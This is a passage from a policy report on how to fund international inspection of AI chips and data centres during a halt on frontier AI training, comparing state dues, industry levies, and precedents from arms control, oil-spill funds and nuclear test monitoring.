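| United Arab Emirates | 0.574% | $2.9 million | 2% | $10 million |
| All others | 32.279% | $161.4 million | 5% | $25 million |

On these assumptions, the compute key more than triples the American bill and cuts almost everyone else's. The United Arab Emirates is the only other country in the table that pays more. China would save $25 million, which might surprise American legislators who think of the agreement as a bargain between equals. The direction of these changes doesn't depend on the exact guesses. The United States pays more under a compute key if it has over 22% of the world's capacity, and China pays less if it has under about 20%.

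The UN scale gives states no reason to change how many chips they own. Under the compute key, a state with less computing capacity to inspect pays less. That might slightly discourage new data centres, which some supporters of a halt would welcome, but it also gives every state a reason to under-declare its chips.

That incentive is small. With 20 million chips and a $500 million budget, each declared chip adds about $25 a year to a small state's dues. A very large payer would save less per hidden chip, because hiding chips raises the charge on those still declared. An H100 costs roughly $31,000, so saving $25 a chip would not justify building a secret data centre. A more realistic worry is careless counting, since officials would have a reason not to look hard for old chips in university basements or spare ones in warehouses. A state caught with undeclared chips could also claim that it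 was only trying to save on its dues, which would make it harder for other members to tell whether it was avoiding dues or hiding a training run.

A verifier could reduce this problem by counting chips from factory records, which the owning state does not control, and by charging several years of back dues on any undeclared chips it found. Neither would be possible at the start. The UN General Assembly requires its scale of assessments to rest on reliable, verifiable and comparable data, and no such data on chips will exist until states have compiled their registers and inspectors have checked them. States that wanted to base dues on compute would probably have to start with the UN scale, which is ready now, and switch later.

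### Fairness to poorer states

Many governments would object that poorer countries did not create frontier AI and should not have to pay to control it. The poorest countries would owe so little that the other members could exempt them at almost no cost. A country assessed at the UN minimum rate would owe $5,000 of the $500 million, and a least developed country would owe at most $50,000. Even if fifty least developed countries each paid that maximum, they would contribute only $2.5 million.

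The objection is stronger for middle-income countries. Brazil would owe $7.1 million a year and Mexico $5.7 million, and neither has a leading AI developer. Supporters of dues can correctly reply that both countries would share in any safety the halt provides, but their governments could fairly answer that American and Chinese companies created the danger.

UN peacekeeping dues offer a compromise. They start from the regular scale but give poorer members discounts, which reach 90% for the least developed countries. According to the United Nations, the five permanent members of the Security Council cover the cost of the discounts in proportion to their regular rates. The UN's *Effective rates of assessment for peacekeeping operations* puts the American rate for 2025 at 26.1584% and the Chinese rate at 23.7851%. On a $500 million budget, the United States would owe about $21 million more than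 at its regular rate, and China about $19 million more. An AI agreement could put a similar surcharge on the states with the largest AI industries, which would go some way towards making them pay for the problem. If the list of states that owe the surcharge were fixed, it would not give any state a reason to hide chips.

### The power of the largest payers

China and the United States, the two largest payers, would have considerable leverage under either key. Together they would now supply 42% of an AI body's budget on the UN scale and 85% under the compute key in the table. China's UN share rose by 4.75 percentage points in 2025, passing 20% for the first time (The Japan Times, 2024).

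Withheld dues seem a more serious problem for a compute key than under-declared chips. If the United States withheld its dues under the UN scale, the inspectorate would lose 22% of its income and could keep operating by delaying purchases and reducing travel. Under the compute key, it would lose 70% and have to close most of its operations within months, so the state with the most data centres to inspect would also be the one best able to shut the inspections down.

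The charge under a compute key is fair, since the chemical weapons rule already makes the inspected state pay, and affordable, since $350 million is about 0.05% of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026. A reserve would help the inspectorate if its main payer still refused to pay. IAEA members pay advances into a working capital fund, and an AI body could use a similar fund to pay its inspectors while it waited for late dues. To cover a full year without the American share, the fund would need $350 million under the compute key, compared with $110 million under the UN scale.

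A cap is the more common protection. The UN caps dues at 22% and UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, at 25%. A cap limits how much of the budget is lost if one state refuses to pay, but other members have to cover the difference. Under a compute key, a 25% cap would cut the American bill from $350 million to $125 million. Spreading the shortfall over the other members would push China above 25%, so it would also pay the capped $125 million. The remaining states, with 15% of the chips, would have to pay $250 million. India would owe $16.7 million, three times its dues on the UN scale. Dues would then no longer be proportional to computing capacity, which was the reason for adopting the key.

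A useful side effect of the cap is that dues give states far above it no reason to hide chips, because declaring another hundred thousand would not change what they pay.

Mixing the keys avoids the worst of these problems. If half the budget followed the UN scale and half followed computing capacity, the United States would owe $230 million and China about $88 million. But the American share would still be 46%. The UN scale with a peacekeeping-style surcharge looks better for the core budget, at least in the first years, because it doesn't require counting chips and no state would pay much more than a quarter. Each state could then pay for visits to its own sites, following the chemical weapons rule.

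A minimum contribution matters more for giving more states a stake in the budget than for the money it raises. At the WTO's minimum rate of 0.015%, the smallest payers would each owe $75,000, compared with $5,000 at the UN minimum. That is still a small sum for most governments, but it might persuade a few to check how the money is spent.

### Separating votes from payments

An agreement can also limit the power of large payers by giving them no extra votes. Curl suggests separating voting rights from dues so that developing countries have a proper say, and he cites CERN, where each member has one vote however much it pays. The test-ban treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention also give each member one vote in their full conferences. If members cannot agree on an important question, the chair delays the vote by 24 hours to look for a compromise. A two-thirds majority then decides, so a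 large payer cannot veto the budget.

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty both compensate the more important states with seats on a smaller executive council. The OPCW's council has 41 members, and five of the ten seats for Western European and other states normally go to those with the most significant chemical industries. On the test-ban treaty's council of 51, at least a third of each region's seats go to states chosen by their nuclear capabilities and other criteria, which can include how much they pay. Each council member still has only one vote. An AI agreement could similarly reserve some seats for states with many data centres or chip factories.

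It is unclear whether the United States and China would accept a budget set by a two-thirds vote, with no veto. They would be opening their most valuable facilities to inspectors whose budget other states could set. The MIRI draft gives both of them a veto, presumably because its designers doubted that they would accept this. They might agree to give up the veto over money while keeping some control over which sites inspectors visit. Even then, a large payer that lost a budget vote could refuse to pay the increase.

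## Levies on AI developers and chipmakers

One reason to charge the AI industry for verification is that companies usually have to pay the taxes they owe, while a state that loses a budget vote can refuse to pay its dues. A levy would also be fairer, because the companies that build AI models and the chips for them create nearly all of the verification work. It would also answer the objection from countries like Brazil, because their taxpayers would pay nothing.

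The industry can easily afford to pay for verification. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), the chip designer Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the three months to 25 October 2026. Four such quarters would come to $430.4 billion, so a 0.1% levy on Nvidia's data-centre sales alone would raise about $430 million a year. That would nearly cover the low case of the earlier estimate, which averages about $460 million a year over five years. The high case averages about $5 billion a year and would need a levy of about 1.2%.

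A levy can also fund the verifier without a yearly vote on spending. A tax normally stays in force until a legislature repeals it, and a treaty or law can send the proceeds directly to the verifier.

How much of this holds up during a halt depends on what the levy charges and who collects it.

### Charging for new chips

A charge on chip sales is simple to run because few companies sell the chips. Who pays depends on how many countries take part. If only the United States imposed the charge, Nvidia could sell its chips elsewhere at the full price, so American buyers would probably bear most of the cost. If every large market charged the same rate, Nvidia couldn't avoid it by selling elsewhere. While chips are scarce, Nvidia presumably already prices them at about as much as buyers will pay, so a worldwide charge would come largely out of its profits. Those profits were $65.3 billion in the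 same quarter, about 600 times what the charge would have been.

Technology industry lobbyists argue that buyers would suffer. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers, Under Section 232* (2026) estimates that a 25% American tariff on chips and servers would work like a 15.6% tax on building data centres and cost the country about $180 billion a year in lost investment and output. CCIA represents companies that would pay the tariff, so its estimate may be too high. Even on that estimate, a 0.1% charge would add only about 0.06% to the cost of a data centre, if the effect scales in proportion.

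Some firms could avoid a charge on sales. Google designs its own AI chips and uses many of them itself, so often there is no sale to tax. A seller could also lower the price of a chip and charge more for the software that comes with it. A fixed charge on each chip as it leaves the factory would prevent both. It would be practical to collect because TSMC makes almost all advanced chips and inspectors would already be counting them there. Most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, which isn't a UN member, so the agreement would need special terms for it. The WTO, for example, admitted Taiwan as a separate customs territory.

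The more serious problem is that a halt might eliminate much of the levy's revenue. If Nvidia's sales fell by 80%, a 0.1% charge would raise $86 million a year, well under half of the $229 million annual running cost of verification in the low case. Sales might not fall that far, especially if manufacturers could still sell inference-only chips, but it seems unwise to fund verification from sales that the halt is likely to reduce.

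Funding the inspectorate with a fixed percentage of chip sales would also give its managers a financial reason to want the halt to end early, because its income would recover when companies started buying chips for training again.

### Charging for chips already installed

Owners could instead pay a yearly charge on each AI chip. With 20 million chips in the world, $21.50 per chip would raise the same $430 million. That is about 0.07% of the price of an H100, or a quarter of a cent per hour. Most owners are cloud companies and other large technology firms, which could pass the charge on to customers, who would hardly notice it.

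Chips already installed would remain after training stopped. The table compares a charge on chip sales with a charge on installed chips over a five-year halt, using pessimistic assumptions for both. It assumes that chip sales are 80% lower throughout, that the charge on installed chips raises nothing from new chips, and that a fifth of the original chips wear out each year.

| Year of the halt | 0.1% of Nvidia's data-centre sales | $21.50 per installed chip | Cost of verification, low case |
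|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $86 million | $430 million | $1,376 million |
| 2 | $86 million | $344 million | $229 million |
| 3 | $86 million | $258 million | $229 million |
| 4 | $86 million | $172 million | $229 million |
| 5 | $86 million | $86 million | $229 million |
| **Total** | **$430 million** | **$1,290 million** | **$2,292 million** |

The charge on installed chips raises three times as much, and would probably raise even more in practice, because owners would keep old chips running longer if they could not buy better ones. But neither charge covers the full cost of verification, and both fall far short in the first year, when the verifier has to buy its equipment.

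As with dues based on computing capacity, the charge is too small to make hiding chips worthwhile. Billing is difficult in practice because nobody has a full list of chips, but the verifier can bill an owner without knowing which building the chips are in. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million chips to owners, and charging for those alone would raise about $340 million, although firms might dispute the numbers.

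A flat charge per chip would also be unfair to owners of older chips, which do much less work. The agreement could instead charge for computing power, using a unit from American export rules called total processing performance (TPP). According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a rule announced in November requires a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre that would give Chinese and certain other foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, at roughly 16,000 TPP each. Some data centres therefore already have to add up their capacity in a unit that a levy could use.

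Owners would probably ask for an exemption for chips they had switched off. The case for one is weak, because checking that those chips stay off also costs money.

### Charging for income from AI

A levy on cloud companies' income from renting out computing power would hold up fairly well during a halt, because the companies would lose customers who train models but keep those who run them. However, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also use their data centres for their own products, which produces no rental income. Tax officials would have to estimate a price for that use or leave it out of the levy. Leaving it out would favour the largest companies over smaller developers that have to rent.

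The fairness argument best supports a charge on developers' revenue, since they want to train frontier models. The charge might bring in more during a halt if companies moved their chips from training to serving customers. A 0.1% rate would raise $100 million for every $100 billion of revenue. Developers with loyal business customers could pass the charge on, while those competing on price would have to absorb more of it.

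AI revenue is hard to define. A search engine that answers questions with a language model earns its money from advertising. A company that gives its model away earns nothing directly from it, however much computing power it used for training. Firms could also book the income in a subsidiary whose government does not apply the levy. Tax authorities routinely handle such problems, but settling them takes years of disputes, and a halt would need money sooner.

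Installed chips look like the best of the four levy bases, because the verifier has to count them anyway and they will still exist when training stops.

### Setting the budget before the rate

The shortfalls in the table come from the fixed rates. Members could instead agree on a budget each year and divide it among the firms in proportion to their chips. If the number of chips fell, the charge per chip would rise and the inspectorate's income would stay the same. In the low case, owners would pay $69 per chip in the first year and $57 in the fifth, when only 4 million of the original chips would be left. Both charges are trivial next to the chip's $31,000 price. Dividing an agreed budget would also remove the inspectorate's financial interest in higher chip sales.

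The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds already work roughly this way. They compensate victims of oil spills from tankers when the shipowner's insurance is not enough. The IOPC Funds explain that states run them but the oil industry pays contributions directly to them. Anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year must contribute. Governments report how much oil each company received, and the Funds use those reports to divide the money they need among the companies. ISCO's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings* (2025) puts the total levy that members agreed in November 2025 at £34.5 million.

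This is probably the closest precedent for an AI levy. It shows that an international body can bill private companies in many countries without each legislature having to approve the money every year. The threshold is also worth copying, because it spares the Funds from collecting from thousands of small firms.

The Funds' main weakness is their reliance on governments to report who owes what. IOPC Funds' *Unreported Contributing Oil* (2026) lists 30 member states that had not completed their reports by the end of 2025, and the Dominican Republic's were missing back to 1999. Many of the 30 are small countries that may have few large oil receivers, so the lost income could be modest. But according to IOPC Funds (2025), states with overdue reports or contributions cannot be elected to the main fund's executive committee, and a second, supplementary fund can delay paying a government's own claims.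 The second fund also treats each member state as receiving at least a million tonnes of oil a year. If companies there receive less, the state pays for the difference, according to the Funds' guide to contributions (2025).

An AI verifier would be in a stronger position because it would have its own register of chips and would not have to rely on what governments reported. It could also threaten to make owners switch off their chips until they paid, which would be a harsher penalty than losing a committee seat. Each idle chip would lose its owner about $17 a day, so four days would cost about as much as the first year's charge. The verifier should do this only as a last resort, because switching off chips that comply with the halt would make it look more concerned with collecting debts than with safety.

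### Iraq, telecommunications and shipping

From 1996, Iraqi oil sales gave the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq an income that didn't depend on any national budget. Iraq had been allowed to export oil only under UN supervision since the 1991 Gulf War, and buyers now paid into an account that the UN controlled. Security Council resolution 986 reserved part of that money for the inspectors' costs, and their share was about 0.8%. The funding continued while Iraq refused to let inspectors in, from the end of 1998 until late 2002. The inspectorate used those years to hire and train staff, so it had a team ready when Iraq let inspectors back in.

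The arrangement worked because the UN controlled the payments, and Iraq accepted that only because it was a defeated country under sanctions. Neither the United States nor China would let an outside body take a share of its companies' sales before the companies received the money. The oil programme also ended in 2003, after the American invasion, and the inspectorate had to operate on the remaining funds until the Security Council closed it in 2007. A levy on chip sales, however well protected, would also raise nothing if sales stopped, which is another reason not to depend on it.

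Companies also pay dues to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and technical standards. They join as "sector members", choose how much to pay above a minimum, and in return help write the standards that their products will have to follow. Only governments vote on the budget. Few companies would pay voluntary dues to an inspectorate that counts their chips, because it has little to offer them in return.

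The ITU's service charges are more relevant. Curl reports that the ITU raised 20.9% of its budget in 2024 from activities such as selling publications and processing radiocommunication filings. An AI verifier could likewise charge for registering data centres. An annual fee of $1 million for each of the 200 large sites in the low case would raise $200 million, enough to cover most of the running costs. But a flat fee would burden small sites heavily, so a charge per chip seems better.

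The most discouraging precedent comes from shipping. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) approved a draft charge on ships that emit more greenhouse gas than a set limit. The vote was 63 to 16, according to Schuler's *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* (2025). Supporters expected the charge to raise up to $15 billion a year from 2030. The money would have gone into an IMO fund for clean fuels, rewards for low-emission ships and help for developing countries, according to Newsmax's *Nations Preserve a Plan to Adopt a Global Fee on Shipping Emissions* (2026).

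Formal adoption was due that October. American officials argued that the charge could act as a carbon tax and raise shipping costs by more than 10%, according to *Talks on net zero shipping framework shelved* (Mishra, 2025). The United States threatened countries that supported the charge with tariffs, sanctions and visa restrictions, and members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to wait a year. In May 2026 members kept the plan but agreed to consider alternatives. In early December they again put off the decision, this time until 2027, according to *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (WSOC-TV, 2026).

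A levy for AI verification would be much smaller than the shipping charge and narrower in purpose, and it would be part of an agreement the United States had already decided it wanted. But the United States objected partly to an international body taxing companies at all, and that objection applies equally to a small tax. Opponents could also delay the levy for a long time, as they did with shipping. That charge had a clear majority in April 2025, but members still had not adopted it twenty months later.

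In the shipping talks, Saudi Arabia has suggested a compromise in which shipowners would invest directly in projects that cut emissions rather than pay into a central fund. A similar arrangement might suit AI better. During a halt, data-centre owners would have to buy their own monitoring devices, and a much smaller common fund would pay the inspectors.

### When a national treasury collects

Having each country collect the levy and pass it on could make collection easier, because governments already know how to tax companies. But American experience suggests that governments often hold up the money instead of passing it on.

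The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, recovers almost all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It bills them by the hour for inspections and reviews, and also charges each licence holder an annual fee. But Congress still sets the agency's budget every year, and the fees then repay the Treasury. The NRC therefore costs taxpayers very little, which presumably makes its budget easier to approve.

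From 1983, nuclear power companies paid the US Nuclear Waste Fund a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour they sold, and mostly passed the cost on to their customers. In return, the government was supposed to start taking away their spent fuel in 1998, but it never did. After the government abandoned its planned storage site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a federal court ruled that the government could no longer justify the fee, and collection stopped in 2014. By then the fund held more than $30 billion, which officials could not spend without Congress's approval.

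A law that reserves money for verification should therefore let the verifier spend it. It should probably also limit how much the fund can save up, since a large unused balance makes lawsuits more likely and politicians may want the money for other uses. The waste fund also suggests that if China refused to admit inspectors during a halt, American companies might sue, arguing that they were paying for a service nobody was providing.

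### What the United States already charges for AI chips

The United States has started charging for some AI chip sales, although not to pay for verification. In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from sales to China of the H20, a less powerful chip. It was unclear what law allowed this, according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025). The Tax Policy Center cites one Wall Street firm's estimate that the arrangement would raise about $2 billion.

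Nobody had settled how the money would be used. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Pay-For-Play Chips Deal Generates Alarm and Optimism* reported that Trump had at different times suggested sending the public rebate cheques from tariff revenue and using that revenue to shrink the deficit. Zafar's *Trump Administration Will Use NVIDIA’s 15% China H20 GPU Sales Tax* reported that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the chip payments would go towards the national debt.

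In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a better chip, the H200, in exchange for 25% of the sales. This time the government chose to collect the money as an import tariff. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States for a security review before they can go to China, and the importer pays the tariff when they enter the United States.

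The tariff exempts chips for data centres in the United States, along with chips for research, startups, public bodies and several other uses. These exemptions are in the presidential proclamation that created the tariff, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). In the first half of 2026, companies imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units without paying any significant amount of the tariff, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). A 0.1% charge on those imports would have raised $143 million, more than half of a year's running costs in the low case.

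The exemption may not last. The proclamation called for an update on the data-centre chip market by 1 July 2026, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. The government had not published that update by late August (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*), and CCIA described the exemption as still under review in October. But when the government proposed new tariffs on more than a dozen economies in late November, it again spared chips and servers, except for an extra charge of up to 10% on technology from China (Mint, *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*). So far the government has been willing to charge for chips that go to China but very reluctant to charge for those in American data centres, which a verification levy would have to cover.

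None of the tariff money is set aside for AI. Customs officials pay tariff revenue into the government's general fund, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Congress decides how to spend it. Congress could reserve some of it for verification, as it did for farmers with a 1935 law that directs 30% of customs duties to agriculture. RFD-TV's *Tariff Revenue Debate Raises Questions for Farmers* reports that most of that money now pays for nutrition programmes. A permanent claim on tariff revenue can therefore last for decades, though the money may end up being spent on something other than its original purpose.

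The legal arguments over the chip charges also affect how a levy should work. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law forbids fees for considering a licence. Lawfare published an argument that the revenue-sharing deals are unlawful taxes, because only Congress can create a tax. Courts allow fees that pay for a government service to exporters, but the Congressional Research Service explains that they are less likely to accept a fee that rises with the value or quantity of the goods. A percentage charge on exported chips would be vulnerable on these grounds. A yearly charge on chips installed in the United States would avoid the ban on export taxes but would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

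Companies may choose not to challenge a legally doubtful charge. The Congressional Research Service points out that the government could refuse export licences if a court struck down the 25% tariff, so firms that sell to China might prefer to pay. Companies might be similarly reluctant to challenge a verification levy if they had to pay it to keep their data centres open during a halt.

It seems better for firms to pay the verifier directly, as oil companies pay the oil-spill funds, with national governments obliged to pursue firms that don't pay. A government could still order its companies to stop paying. In China, where the state has great influence over large companies, a levy on firms may differ little in practice from government dues. But a government would have to visibly decide to stop the payments, which is harder than leaving dues out of its budget.

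### Can firms pay their inspectors without controlling them?

An inspectorate paid by AI companies might go easy on them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares this risk to the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, ignored signs of fraud while earning millions from Enron in consulting fees.

Developer-paid audits of AI models can have the same weakness. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. The governor vetoed it, and SB 53, which he signed in 2025, does not require such audits. Under a rule like SB 1047's, the company chooses the auditor, so an auditor known to be strict may lose business. Audits would also raise little money for an international body. Curl estimates that charging about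 45 AI companies $200,000 each would bring in around $10 million a year, about 2% of the average cost in the low case.

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund to separate companies from the people who assess them. Leading developers would pay in perhaps 0.05% of what they invest in general-purpose AI, which would have been $10 million to $50 million for each top company in 2025. An independent non-profit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors, who would have to move to a different company after a set period. The assessors would examine AI models, whereas inspectors during a halt would mostly examine chips, but a fund for inspectors could work in much the same way.

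If Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon contributed 0.05% of the $725 billion they planned to invest in 2026, they would pay about $363 million, or less if a halt cut their investment. But contributions would be voluntary at first, so a company that disliked its assessment could stop contributing. The fund's first money would come from the Frontier Model Forum, a body that AI companies set up.

A compulsory rate deals with that threat, but companies could still lobby to keep the rate low. The American nuclear industry has had some success with this, since a 2019 law caps the annual fee for each operating reactor at its 2015 level plus inflation. The NRC can still inspect any plant it chooses, but it cannot raise the fee above this cap to make up for a tight budget. An AI treaty could set a minimum budget, so that companies would have to persuade several governments to weaken it.

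Pooling the money protects the inspectorate's independence only if many firms contribute. Nvidia would pay most of any levy on chip sales, so the inspectorate would have a strong reason not to upset it. A levy on installed chips would depend much less on any one firm, because ownership of chips is more spread out. The largest cloud and internet companies bought 56% of what Nvidia's data-centre business sold in its latest quarter, and smaller cloud companies, manufacturers and other customers bought the rest.

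Preventing companies from choosing their inspectors may matter most. The verifier could assign teams at random and change them often, so that no company could reward a lenient team. In nuclear inspection, states can refuse individual IAEA inspectors. If an AI agreement gave states the same right, a company could ask its government to reject the inspectors it feared.

None of this stops a company from offering an inspector a job. Koivula and Tlaie mention this risk and the risk that assessors own shares in the companies they assess. The danger is greater in a halt because few people have the necessary skills, and AI companies can pay them far more than an international body can. The agreement could ban inspectors from owning AI shares and make them wait a year or two before joining a company they had inspected. These rules would put off some good candidates, so the inspectorate would have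 to pay more to recruit them.

The comparison with Enron is also imperfect in a way that favours a levy. Enron gained from a weak audit, and the losses fell mainly on investors and employees. In a halt, a company that obeys the rules loses if a rival secretly keeps training, so each company has good reason to want strict inspections of the others. American developers in particular would want thorough inspections in China. But the companies might all want the halt to end early, and neither pooling their money nor assigning inspectors by lot would remove that shared interest. The agreement should therefore let states decide when training resumes and give the companies that pay the levy no part in that decision.

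## National programmes and donated money

A government that pays for verification from its own budget can begin before there is any agreement to verify, using laboratories, staff and security clearances it already has. Raising the money through dues would first require a treaty, and levies would require at least a tax law.

National budgets also fund intelligence agencies, which are best able to find a hidden data centre. The Institute for Progress compares their role to nuclear inspection, where American intelligence agencies track fissile material and support the IAEA's investigations. An international inspectorate could not intercept communications or recruit informants inside a Chinese ministry, and no member state would want it to.

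Secrets are also easier to protect in a national programme. An American company would probably show its own government things that it would hide from a team with foreign members. The Institute thinks domestic enforcement may not need new technology, because a government can threaten its own companies with legal action.

Even if no halt happens, verification tools could help catch chip smugglers or show a customer where its data went, so legislators who think a halt is unlikely could still vote to fund them.

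When a country funds its own verification, its rival still has to believe the results. China would put little trust in an American assurance that US companies had stopped training. Nuclear test monitoring is a useful precedent, because the United States paid for most of its own methods and then had to persuade the Soviet Union to accept them.

### Project Vela

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. American policy was to sign only if an effective control system could police the ban, according to *Vela Uniform, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a paper written during the talks. Underground tests were especially hard to police because they can look like earthquakes on a seismograph.

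In September 1959 the Defense Department gave its research agency, ARPA (now DARPA), money for a programme called Vela. According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), its aims were to detect smaller explosions, distinguish them from earthquakes, locate them more precisely and develop methods for on-site inspection.

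The programme spent $202 million on seismology before 1970. Prices have risen roughly tenfold since the mid-1960s, so that is around $2 billion today, nearly four times the earlier estimate's high case for research and test clusters. The comparison is a little unfair because much of Vela's money went on installing and running large groups of seismometers, though the $202 million excludes the satellites.

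The Vela satellites, the first two of which were launched in 1963, carried sensors to detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. DARPA's *Vela* also describes a worldwide network of standardised seismographs for detecting underground tests. The agency paid for research projects and workshops in other countries, so scientists outside the United States understood the methods and could check American claims.

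The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. They banned the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory. The Institute for Progress expects a similar limit on AI agreements. It warns that without better tools, "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it, because governments could not verify anything more selective.

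ARPA's seismic research budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, then recovered to $16 million by 1987. From 1983 a growing share of the budget paid for regional seismic stations and a computing centre, the Center for Seismic Studies, which according to the National Research Council became the prototype of the CTBTO's International Data Centre. By the time the comprehensive test ban opened for signature in 1996, the United States had paid for much of a working model of its most complicated part.

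That is an encouraging precedent for national funding, but it took 37 years. It also depended on seismographs being able to detect explosions from thousands of kilometres away. Satellites can also find large data centres remotely, but they cannot show what the chips are doing. A power meter or network tap works only inside the building, with the owner's permission.

A national programme may also neglect tools that need another country's permission. For 1997, the US Energy Department budgeted $69.6 million for research on monitoring the test ban, including $45.1 million for satellite systems and $0.2 million for on-site inspection. Satellites are expensive and other agencies may have worked on inspection, so the gap doesn't prove neglect. Still, any government has a reason to prefer tools it can use alone. During a halt, most of the checking would have to happen on someone else's premises,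 so a country that funded only its intelligence agencies would be poorly prepared for it.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. By 1988 the United States had still not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted that distant seismographs could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. That year the two governments agreed to test their methods together, and each measured an explosion at the other's test site.

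Soviet scientists took their instruments to Nevada in August, and Americans took theirs to Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. The Americans preferred to measure the explosion with a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed of the crushing showed the explosion's size. The Soviets preferred seismic measurements. After both tests, each side could compare its readings with the other's. In 1990 the two countries signed a new protocol that allowed both methods, and the treaty took effect that December.

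Something similar should be possible for AI. Chinese engineers could bring their own meters to an American data centre, and American engineers could take theirs to a Chinese one. The hosts would run a mixture of training and inference while the visitors tried to tell which was which. At the earlier figure of $17 a day for an idle chip, lending a site of 10,000 chips for a month would cost its owner only about $5 million.

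However, the experiment would prove less than the nuclear one did. An explosion has a single size that the host can't change afterwards, whereas a data centre's work changes all the time. An owner could behave well during a month of tests and still learn from them how to fool the meters later. The two governments in 1988 had also already signed the treaty they were trying to verify.

### An American plan for AI verification

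The Institute for Progress wants the United States to start a programme of this kind now. Its plan centres on an AI Verification Consortium, which industry would lead jointly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that evaluates advanced AI models.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Amounts the Institute gives |
|---|---|---|
| Verification consortium | Government, industry and philanthropists together | None |
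| Hardware testbeds | AI and cloud companies, by donating hardware | Tens of millions of dollars for an ideal cluster |
| Prize competitions | Philanthropists, possibly with federal agencies | None, but a similar industry-funded contest paid out over $4 million |
| Verifiable data centre | Industry, cloud companies and non-profits | None |
| Defence and science agency programmes | DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) | $1.5 billion over ten years, for a wider NSF initiative |
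| Intelligence monitoring | Intelligence agencies | None |

The consortium would decide what needs checking and by when, give grants to technical teams and coordinate most of the other projects. Philanthropists could set it up alone, but the Institute thinks government involvement is probably crucial, because the leading companies might not cooperate closely without it and officials know best what an international agreement would have to verify.

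The testbeds would let researchers tamper with verification devices and try to break them. Donated servers are a sensible way to equip them, since companies already own the hardware and most research teams can't afford it. But the donors would also decide what gets tested. A testbed with only Nvidia chips would not show whether a device works on the Chinese-made chips that an inspector would also find in China.

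The simpler of the two kinds of prize would pay whoever solves a well-defined problem, such as using power readings to recognise a training run that its owner is trying to disguise. A series of contests called ZPrize did this for a branch of cryptography that could one day help verify AI work. Average speeds improved by 2.3 to 11.3 times, depending on the category, and one improved by as much as 150 times. Such contests appeal to donors because a failed one costs almost nothing.

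The other kind is a larger competition between teams, which could include national AI institutes. Each team would get a small cluster and a research budget, and the teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement undetected and to teams that proved that another team had broken one. This seems the most valuable of the donor-funded ideas, because it would show which tools fail before governments relied on them. The Institute accepts that no competition will match the effort a major intelligence service would put into cheating on a real agreement.

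The consortium would bring the parts together in the data centre and show that they can run advanced AI at an acceptable cost. RAND's prices for a secure facility give only a rough idea of what this might cost.

DARPA would build working prototypes, with Vela as the model, while the NSF paid for the underlying science. The NSF would not need new money from Congress, because it has already set aside $1.5 billion for its X-Labs initiative, which supports technical work too large for ordinary university laboratories. Verification would have to compete with every other field for this money, but 5% of it would be $75 million, enough for two programmes of the size Ammann and Dalrymple propose. The Institute adds that if philanthropists fill the gap, the NSF should spend its limited funds elsewhere. That is reasonable for the NSF, but a donation would then not always increase total funding for verification.

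The last proposal is for intelligence agencies to find out where other countries keep large numbers of chips and what they use them for. The agencies would use satellite images, infrared sensors, intercepted communications, informants and supply-chain records. If governments reached an agreement before the technical tools were ready, these agencies would probably have to do much of the checking.

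All of this is a request for money, so a planner should not count any of it as income until an agency or donor commits a sum.

### What governments and investors are spending

It is uncertain how much the United States, the European Union and China spend on compute verification, and some of the American and Chinese work is presumably secret. The Institute for Progress reports that about 50 people work on technical AI verification. If each costs $400,000 a year, the world spends roughly $20 million a year on the work that isn't secret. That is less than the low case, in which three research projects alone would cost $30 million a year. It is also unclear what share of the money comes from governments, foundations and investors.

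Funding for compute verification is easy to overcount, as one British programme shows. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, has a programme called Safeguarded AI. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* puts its budget at £59 million. But the programme now tests whether AI can help prove mathematically that software is secure, to defend important systems against cyberattack. This is a different kind of verification, and an inspector could not use it to determine whether anyone was training a model.

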